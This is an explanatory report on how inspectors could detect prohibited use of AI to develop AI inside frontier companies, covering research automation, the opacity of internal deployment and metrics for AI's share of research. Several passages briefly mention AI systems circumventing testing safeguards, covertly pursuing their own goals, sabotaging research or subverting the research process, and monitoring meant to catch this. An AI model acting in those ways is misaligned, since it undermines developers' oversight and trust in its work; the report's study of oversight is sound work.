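# Detecting prohibited AI-driven AI development inside frontier developers

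## What would be prohibited and how AI research is done

Research automation is the use of AI to do any amount of the work of AI research and development. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now do this daily, mostly through internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model it developed itself, whether or not the public also has access. This could become a loop, because a better model can do more research, which can produce a better model. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, uses the term recursive self-improvement for the end point of this loop, where the process needs no human intervention.

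Politicians, campaigners and some AI companies have asked for limits on the use of AI to develop AI. "Prohibited use" here means whatever research automation a given rule forbids. The proposals differ on what to forbid, and some don't specify it. Any such rule depends on outsiders finding out what happens inside a company, so an inspector needs to know how AI research works and whether people or AI systems now do each part of it.

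### The stages of AI research

A model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. Training and inference both use compute, the processing done by AI chips. Companies measure compute in operations, chip-hours or money.

A researcher might start with the idea that a different mix of training data would make a model better at mathematics. To design an experiment, the researcher decides how large the test models should be, what to hold constant between them and what result would count as success. The researcher then writes the code and runs the experiment, training several small models side by side on a cluster of chips. Next, the researcher analyzes the results to check whether any difference is real or comes from noise or a bug. If the improvement holds up,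 the new mix goes into a full training run, which can occupy a large share of the company's chips for weeks.

AI contributes most in the middle of this sequence. The most detailed public account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay that draws on internal data about the company's model Claude. By May, Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by spring, though opinions differed. An automated Claude reviewer also reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer retrospectively and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat site. One copy of a model can therefore write a change and another can review it, under some human oversight.

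Anthropic tests every new model on running experiments towards a fixed goal. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the starting speed. The task suits a machine unusually well because timing the code shows whether each attempt worked, and many research questions have no such measure. Still, the work at OpenAI looks similar. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an employee there who says the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running the experiments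 and people directing them.

Experiment design is a newer area. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had given a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

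Analysis is harder to score. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. To test the separate skill of deciding what to do next, Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher was about to take a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. Anthropic had picked moments where the human choice left room for improvement, and a Claude judge may favour Claude's answers. Neither score therefore shows that Claude has better judgment than the staff, and the rise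 from one model to the next is better evidence than either score.

AI agents already troubleshoot training runs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. In about two hours, Claude isolated the debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would have taken two to three days of human work.

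The AI Security Institute wrote in November that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic likewise found that its largest remaining gaps were in choosing goals, though its measurements date from the spring and newer models have come out since. OpenAI has since placed its model GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" category for AI self-improvement, a first for the company according to ai-monitor's German commentary *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

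### From coding assistant to autonomous project

A single company can use AI in very different ways, as Anthropic has. Until 2023, its staff wrote their own code. From 2023, they asked chatbots for short snippets and copied the output into a text editor, so a person handled every line. They then began using coding agents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to take a series of actions with little or no human input in between. In 2025, these agents could write and edit entire files. Today's agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic has not given a date for the last step, in which agents would build and train models themselves.

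This became possible as AI models became able to complete longer tasks. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete ones that take twelve hours. METR, a nonprofit that measures this, put Claude Mythos Preview at sixteen hours or more, close to the limit of what its tests could measure. As the tasks have grown, the person in charge has gone from reviewing single lines to reviewing whole files, and then to reviewing the outcome of a day's work by several agents.

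### Who has asked for limits

The call backed by the most governments is among the least specific. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They wrote that the rapid development of frontier models "poses serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed", and mentioned systems that had circumvented testing safeguards. According to Stanciuc's summary in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body. Neither measure would by itself stop a company from handing its research to AI.

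Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, welcomed the leaders' statement but urged countries to go further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called on them to press companies to "immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement" until research has made it safe, and credited the demand to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. Brakel also wanted public investment in hardware that could verify a later agreement between China and the United States. The wording leaves open what counts as recursive self-improvement. If it means research without any human intervention, Anthropic says it has not reached that point ("We are not there yet"), and the limit would bind no one today. If it means any contribution by AI to the next model, the limit would cover most of what frontier developers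 do.

On the same day, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic published a white paper on the subject. They warned that a year's worth of advances could arrive within weeks (Olson, 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). They asked for government visibility into research automation and for ways to slow or pause it if necessary, rather than for a ban.

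The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, based his proposal on human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the published account of his evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, gives the core principle as "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wanted an international agreement under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts check how developers manage those risks. In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) had told him that there are "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (quoted in Faisal, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, 2026).

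Anthropic's support for a slowdown is conditional. In its June essay, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the essay's two authors, compared the present situation to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. A meaningful pause would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" (quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations). It would also need a credible way for each lab to show that it had slowed. In July, the signatories of a further letter asked for tools to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time (Fortune, 2026).

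The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, went further in a draft international agreement of November 2025. The draft would cap the size of training runs and restrict research into more capable AI. An inspector enforcing such an agreement would have to establish what an experiment was about, and it would hardly matter whether a person or an AI agent had run it.

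### Doubts about the danger and about the remedy

There is still no agreement on how close self-improvement is. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark put the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. The experts convened by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for *When AI Builds AI* (2026) disagreed on how far automation could go, although they met in July 2025, before most of the evidence above existed. The white paper by Hinton and others itself lists things that could prevent a runaway: too little compute, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and long training runs. The length of training runs counts against the Council on Foreign Relations' forecast that innovation will shrink from months to "literally seconds", because even if an agent rewrites code in seconds, the resulting model still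 has to be trained.

A sceptic can also accept all of Anthropic's figures and object that people still choose the problems, and that this choice matters most. Anthropic answers that breakthroughs arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which its agents do well. This is a good argument that agents can speed up progress, but a weaker one that they can make progress without people. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may never produce the judgment needed to choose problems.

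Other critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa as saying of the company's essay, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", and also finds the company short on specifics. Fortune repeats the old worry that a pause would give China an advantage, which the July letter's demand for international verification in effect responds to. A less discussed drawback is that a blanket ban on research automation would also have stopped the April experiment in which agents designed all their own tests, which was safety research.

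### Whether any law forbids it

As of early December 2026, no law in force appears to forbid developers from using AI to build stronger AI. The European Union's AI Act prohibits practices such as social scoring, but not research automation. California and New York have enacted laws on frontier models, but these deal with safety plans and incident reporting. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lawmakers behind what they consider the three strongest state laws wrote that the question of how to protect the public had become "even more urgent". Britain relies on voluntary commitments from frontier companies, and in a letter published by the UK Parliament, the writer asked ministers whether these "current voluntary commitments" were still sufficient.

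The US government has acted against particular models. Fortune reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. But export controls govern who may receive a technology, while a rule against research automation would have to govern how a company uses a model it already has.

### Degree, purpose and human control

A law against any use of AI in AI research would be easy to enforce but useless, because it would immediately put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in breach. All three use their models this way, according to ai-monitor. A workable rule has to separate permitted uses from prohibited ones. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a security nonprofit, raises the same problem of how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement,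 and which set-ups call for stronger safeguards.

An inspector might have to establish different facts depending on which limits are adopted. Hinton and colleagues want a power to slow research automation when it goes too fast, which would require finding out how much of the work AI does and how much faster the research moves as a result. Anthropic has put the share of its research and development that AI leads at 26 percent, but that figure depends on what "leads" means. The limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft depend on the purpose of the work, which an inspector can seldom tell from the tool. An agent that makes training code run faster does the same thing whether the code will train a safety experiment or the company's next flagship model.

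Burnham's principle requires a finding on human control, the subject on which formal records can be most misleading. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude produces code faster than people can read it. An engineer in that position can approve every change while controlling very little of the work. Suppose two teams at one company each finish a project in the same week, with agents writing all the code and running all the experiments. On one team, a researcher chose the hypothesis, read the failed runs and changed course twice. On the other, someone approved a summary at the end. The two projects could still look identical in their code and the chip-hours they used.

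## Why internal use is harder to observe than a public release

Someone outside the company could not even see the code and chip-hours of those two projects to compare them. Most public information about AI models comes out when they are released, and a company that only uses a model internally has no need to publish any.

### What a release leaves behind

A public release gives people outside the developer access to the model. Customers try it on their own problems and complain when it misbehaves. Independent researchers test it and publish the scores. The developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. It also posts a price, which gives a rough idea of what the model costs to run. Because the release date is public, anyone can compare one model with the next and estimate how fast the developer is improving.

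Internal use creates none of the public evidence that a release does. An engineer can start using a new model without any customer noticing. When export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its customers noticed at once, but they could not tell whether Anthropic's own researchers kept using the two models.

Even someone who knew which models a developer's staff used would not know what they used them for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI researchers who have used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. OpenAI also sells Codex to programmers, who might use it to repair a shopping site. If a rule forbade only the researchers' use, an inspector would have to look at the instructions given to the agent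 and the files it changed.

The developer holds the records of internal use. A customer can keep a copy of an exchange with a model, but when an employee uses it, the prompts, logs, resulting code and records of which chips ran what all stay on the company's machines. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company decides how long to keep them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose much more about internal use, but they concede that outsiders could hardly confirm those disclosures without access to the models and surrounding systems.

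### Six weeks of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a well-documented example of the delay. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems. For the first time, the company reviewed a model's behaviour for 24 hours before making it widely available to staff. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that an early version of the model became available internally on 24 February.

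An outsider that day would have thought Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier that month. Anthropic's latest Risk Report, its regular public assessment of the dangers from its models, discussed nothing more capable. The company's policy extends these reports to internal models only when Anthropic itself determines that they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

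The public learned of Mythos 30 days later, by accident. Anthropic's publishing software made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, and a draft announcement of the model was among close to 3,000 unpublished files that anyone could find. Nolan (2026) first reported the leak on 26 March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of early-access customers. The draft existed only because Anthropic planned to announce the model, so a company that meant to keep a model internal would have no such draft to leak.

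Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. It had decided against general release but offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. This was the first system card Anthropic had published for a model it did not make generally available.

Anthropic's own staff were relying on the model by then. The forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* highlights a passage in which Anthropic described using it "quite broadly", often with more permissions and less frequent human interaction than earlier models. If any of that work had broken a rule on research automation, a regulator relying on public information would not have known about the model until the leak, or when its use began until the system card came out. Outsiders can measure this six-week delay only because the company eventually published, and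 they have no way to measure the delay for a model they have never heard of.

### The case against waiting for release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why tests before release come too late. A powerful AI model can do harm before it has any outside users, whereas cars and drugs, which go through crash tests and clinical trials before sale, mainly endanger the people who use them. Thieves can steal the model's parameters, an employee can misuse it, and an agent with the wrong goals can sabotage research inside the company, possibly during training. METR compared this to research on dangerous pathogens, where strict security begins long before there is a product. It still considered testing before release necessary, but wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also acknowledged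 a drawback of openness, since keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection against theft.

A few months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, added an economic argument. Stix and colleagues argued that researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company, so a company that automates their work gains a lead and can use its better models to extend it. The company then has less and less reason to let competitors see those models. They therefore expected companies to release less, and perhaps to keep some of their best systems internal for as long as they used them.

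They feared that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could gain resources and influence over later models while it automated research, or that a company could gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed. Among other measures, they proposed that each company write system cards before internal use begins, share critical information with government agencies, set up two internal oversight bodies, and limit which employees could use the most advanced systems.

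So far the evidence for their prediction is mixed. Anthropic did withhold Mythos Preview, but it cited the danger of cyberattacks, not competition. It has since released Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the two configurations of a single new model. Selling access also helps pay for chips, which gives companies a strong reason not to keep every model internal. Still, *AI Isn't Just Improving* summarises interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom thought companies would increasingly reserve advanced coding or AI research systems for internal use.

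Developers have done some of what METR and Apollo Research asked. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, as METR had wanted, although the review lasted only a day. The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after the review, while Anthropic was monitoring its staff's use of the model. That supports METR's point that the risk begins before release, and it also means that testing a model before internal use can't replace monitoring that use.

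Outsiders have also learned more about internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the strongest models they were using internally, in what Charnock and colleagues call the first cross-company assessment of this kind. In September 2026, Anthropic clarified its 26 percent figure for AI-led research. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI now says the public needs to understand how AI systems are driving research inside the companies.

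Information about internal use is still unusual enough to make news. In October, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race to Build Self-Improving AI* (Perrigo, 2026) called a report on the companies' pursuit of self-improving AI "a rare look". METR could examine the companies' internal models only because the companies agreed to it.

### Which models count as internal

A rule about internal deployment has to define the term, and researchers disagree on how. Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when it is available "exclusively for the developing organization". Charnock and colleagues count any model that performs privileged tasks inside the company, even if outsiders can use it too. They define privileged tasks as work that materially shapes the developer's research, development or infrastructure, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models,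 and maintaining the systems that train and run them.

The two definitions give different results for Mythos Preview. Under the first, it stopped being an internal deployment when the first early-access customer received it, even though Anthropic's engineers could keep using it as before. Under the second, it remained one for as long as they used it for research. The public version of Codex would never meet the first definition, even while it was debugging its successor's training. Conversely, an unreleased frontier model that only drafted office emails would meet the first definition but not the second.

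The definition based on exclusive use is easier to check, because an inspector only has to establish whether anyone outside the company has access. But a company could escape it by giving access to one friendly customer. The definition based on privileged tasks covers the work that a rule on research automation is about, but an inspector would have to know what a model was doing before deciding whether the rule covered it, and the company holds that information. It is more practical for the inspector to start with every model the developer's staff use, public or not, and then ask the company what each one does.

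Existing law may already apply to some internal use. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts on AI from the United States and the European Union. In most of them, "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, and a few definitions explicitly included internal use. But much of this depends on interpretation, and a company could contest the broader reading.

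### What outsiders can infer

Job advertisements are among the most direct public signs of internal work. In *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, OpenAI seeks staff for a Recursive Self-Improvement team, which builds AI systems to "accelerate and ultimately conduct high-quality research". The new staff will design tests of research judgment, build research agents and connect OpenAI's models to its research infrastructure. They will also create metrics for the effect on research productivity, which an inspector who read the advertisement would know to ask for. The advertisement is good evidence of what OpenAI wants to do, but not of how far it has got. A company that faced a ban could also describe its vacancies more vaguely.

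Chip purchases show roughly how much work a company could do, but not what the work is, because the same chips can serve customers, train a flagship model or run thousands of small experiments for an agent. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report what share of their internal inference runs on the models that do privileged tasks. A rise in that share could mean that automation is advancing, but an outsider can't calculate the share from the number of chips.

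The pace of releases can make a company's research look slower or faster than it is. In February 2026, Anthropic released one model and began using a much better one internally, but outsiders could see only the release. A company might also split one large improvement into several products, and the more frequent releases would look like faster research.

Benchmark scores are more informative, but outsiders can usually test only the models they can access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Adding the unreleased models that METR examined makes the acceleration clear. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies can run their models with vastly more compute than their customers can. Even a test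 of the same model may therefore understate what it does inside the company.

The public version may also be weaker by design. Anthropic announced safeguards for Fable 5 that would make it less useful for some AI research without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison, who objected to the secrecy, quotes the methods: altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or adjusting a small number of its parameters. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but that small share might well include outside researchers testing whether Fable 5 can automate AI research.

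A low score in an outside test is weak evidence that a company has automated little of its research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by David Owen and Lynette Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes one such test. Agents were asked to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is evidence that the agents could not yet replace a research team on that problem. But a company's research can still speed up a great deal if people choose the ideas and agents do most of the remaining work.

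Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than Anthropic's previous trend would have predicted, which could have been a sign that AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic concluded that the gains had other causes, though it was less confident in its overall conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. Outsiders could see the jump in the published scores but did not have the internal records needed to check Anthropic's explanation.

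## Choosing measures of how much AI research is done by AI

Even an inspector with access to those internal records would have to decide what to count, because research has no natural unit. In Anthropic's April study of weak supervisors, for example, AI did all the experiments but made very few of the decisions that shaped the project, because people had chosen the problem and the scoring rules.

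A regulator could count what AI produces, such as merged code, finished tasks or whole projects. It could track how researchers spend their time, or estimate how much faster research has become. Or it could look at AI's authority, meaning which major decisions AI takes part in and which actions it may take without approval.

### The figures companies have published

Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures of this kind in 2026. Anthropic's figures appeared in its June essay and in a September post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. OpenAI's appeared in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, also from September, and in its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*.

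| Developer and period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | about 4 times | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, as estimated by the median of 130 research staff |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | over 80 percent | Lines of merged code that the company's records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Code merged per day by the typical engineer, compared with 2024 |
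| OpenAI, mid-August 2026 | 3.1 | Eight-hour days of agent running time for each day of human work |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | 26 percent | Model research and development led by Claude |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 46 percent | Tasks given to agents that would take a person two to four hours and that the agents completed unaided |

The AI share of merged code is fairly easy to compute if the company records who or what wrote each change. At Anthropic, it was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers its later figure of 80 percent conservative, because its attribution records have gaps and some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated automatically rather than written by people. Its leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Whether such code is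 counted would matter to an inspector, because researchers may run the code for an experiment once and never merge it, so a count of merged code can miss much of the research.

Code per engineer has a different problem, the choice of baseline. The opening of Anthropic's essay compares today's output with 2021 to 2025, while the body compares it with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines can't give exactly the same multiple. Anthropic also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

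The 26 percent figure, which comes from the same company a few months later, is less than a third of the merged-code share. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level prompt, so if a researcher directs every step, Claude can write nearly all the code on a project without leading anything. Anthropic could therefore truthfully say that AI does either 26 percent or over 80 percent of its research.

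OpenAI's figure of 46 percent, up from 23 percent in March, is a percentage of the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not of all their tasks. If researchers hand over harder problems, the rate can fall while automation rises. The mix of tasks also affects the rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of coding tasks for inference. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would have a success rate of 52 percent. If it moved to three checks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66 percent with no improvement in the agents.

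"Unaided" is an important part of the definition. In its September analysis, OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks it estimated would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. An inspector would want to check a sample of those judgments by hand.

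The figure of 3.1 days of agent work per human workday measures running time, so an agent that ran for 24 hours and achieved nothing would still count as three workdays.

A more basic objection to measuring any "share of work" is that having AI changes what work a company does. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, called the fraction of work done by AI relatively useless as a measure for this reason. Anthropic's essay gives an example. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened. The fixes raised the AI share of the company's code, although Claude took over no work that people had been doing.

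### Fourteen metrics in four groups

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) gives the fullest list of alternatives. It proposes 14 metrics, which do not include the share of merged code, and discusses how feasible each is to collect, how it could mislead and how commercially sensitive it is.

Five of the metrics come from experiments. They measure how well AI performs on research tasks, how people, AI and mixed teams compare on the same tasks, whether a company's monitoring would catch an AI told to sabotage research, whether AI systems show misaligned behaviour, and how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Two rely on surveys: one asks staff how they use AI and how much it helps, and the other asks how far AI was involved in major decisions. Three come from daily operations: how researchers spend their time, how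 many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. The last four describe the organisation: the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the distribution of compute, compute's share of research spending, and the list of actions AI may take with or without approval.

The table gives the ratings by Chan and colleagues for the metrics most useful to an inspector.

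| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | High | Low | Measures what AI could do, not what staff use it for |
| Staff estimates of AI use and speed-up | High | Low | Subjective |
| Researchers' time | Moderate | Low to moderate | Misses mental effort and work away from the screen |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Hiring also changes for unrelated reasons |
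| Actions AI may take without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from policy |
| Defects in AI-generated work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high | Counts only the defects that someone finds |
| AI involvement in major decisions | Low to moderate | High | Staff may understate it |

The measures that are easiest to collect tend to be the least informative about a violation. Companies already publish test results, but these are weak evidence of what happens on a normal working day. Tests also stop registering progress once models score too close to the maximum, and by February most of Anthropic's own tests of autonomous research were saturated in this way. Writing for METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

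How researchers spend their time is a more revealing measure. Software would classify what is on a researcher's screen as either direct research, such as writing code or designing experiments, or work with AI, such as instructing agents and reviewing their output. A large shift from direct research to work with AI would be strong evidence of automation, though it could also have other causes, such as a change in the company's priorities. Staff may also reasonably object to having their screens monitored.

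To measure AI's part in major decisions, a company could attach a short questionnaire to the approval form for a large training run. The person signing would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. Of the 14 measures, this one comes closest to measuring human control directly, but it is one of the hardest to collect because the company must first define which decisions count. OpenAI instead classified what its agents wrote and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. That is weak evidence about decisions, since a one-line recommendation can redirect a month of work.

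A permission list records whether an AI system may change production code, start a training run, deploy a model or open sensitive data, and who must approve each action. It takes little work to produce because any company that uses agents must already have settled these questions. An inspector can also compare the list with what agents actually did. Here too, the list can overstate human control if an engineer approves everything but controls little of the work.

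Staff numbers are a limited measure of automation because a company might keep hiring while it automates most tasks. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since each researcher can do more with AI. They also warn that most of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened. If people still do only one essential job, such as setting the direction of research, automating it could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

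### From faster people to faster progress

Speed-up and acceleration are the relevant measures for proposed rules about the pace of research. Speed-up is how much faster people complete research work with AI help than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier reference period, and a large speed-up can produce a small acceleration.

Part of the reason is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation. Under this rule, the parts of a process that have not become faster limit how much faster the whole can get. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55% of its original time (50% for the other work and 5% for coding), so it finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. Human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

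The same reasoning helps to interpret the eightfold rise in code. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise means either that coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time or that they now produce more code for each hour of other work. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, has used a model of this kind to estimate the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers from the code figure, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before while finding good ones about as often, and in such a company the amount of code rises much faster than the number of useful results.

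Researchers also disagree about how much faster AI progress becomes when staff are more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times larger than it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a speed-up of about 40 times and estimates that about 5 times would be enough. With estimates this far apart, a regulator can't be confident how a limit on staff speed-up would affect the pace of AI progress.

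Acceleration can be measured directly from AI capabilities, without relying on people's reports of their own productivity, but the measurement doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in April 2024, when AI agents could do very little research. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. An inspector who took the faster progress as proof of automated research would have accused the companies of something they could not yet do. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic recently sped up to roughly double its earlier rate. Inspectors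 would need to establish the cause of that acceleration too before treating it as evidence of automated research.

### Can staff judge their own speed-up?

Since speed-up is hard to observe, companies ask their staff to estimate it. METR tested the accuracy of such estimates in a randomized trial, which Joel Becker and colleagues published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

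The AI models in that trial date from early 2025, so the slowdown doesn't show how agents affect a researcher's speed today. The finding about self-assessment is more likely to still hold, because the participants were skilled and had just done the work, yet believed AI had sped them up.

METR started a second, larger trial in August 2025 and published early results in February 2026, along with reasons to distrust them. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both margins of error included no effect. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, so the trial lost many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.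 METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates and decided to change the trial's design.

A regulator who ordered a similar trial inside a frontier developer would probably have the same trouble. OpenAI's median researcher used more than $600 worth of agents a day in August, and $2,400 worth according to figures the company published in November. Few people who work that way would volunteer to spend half their week without AI. It becomes harder to find out what the work would look like without these tools as they improve.

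The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated in a March poll is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's research. But there could still be a gain even if the estimate is far off, and code output began rising before the poll.

The programmers METR studied overestimated the help they got from AI. Surveys can also underestimate that help, especially when a low answer is convenient for the company. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research to a dangerous degree. Because most of its tests were saturated, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the surrounding software.

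METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the survey. The lowest probability available was "<50% chance", so someone who thought the risk was 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 49 percent. The introduction told staff that their answers would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the table containing the question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five people who initially gave a more worrying answer to clarify what they had meant, but did not contact those whose answers were reassuring to do the same.

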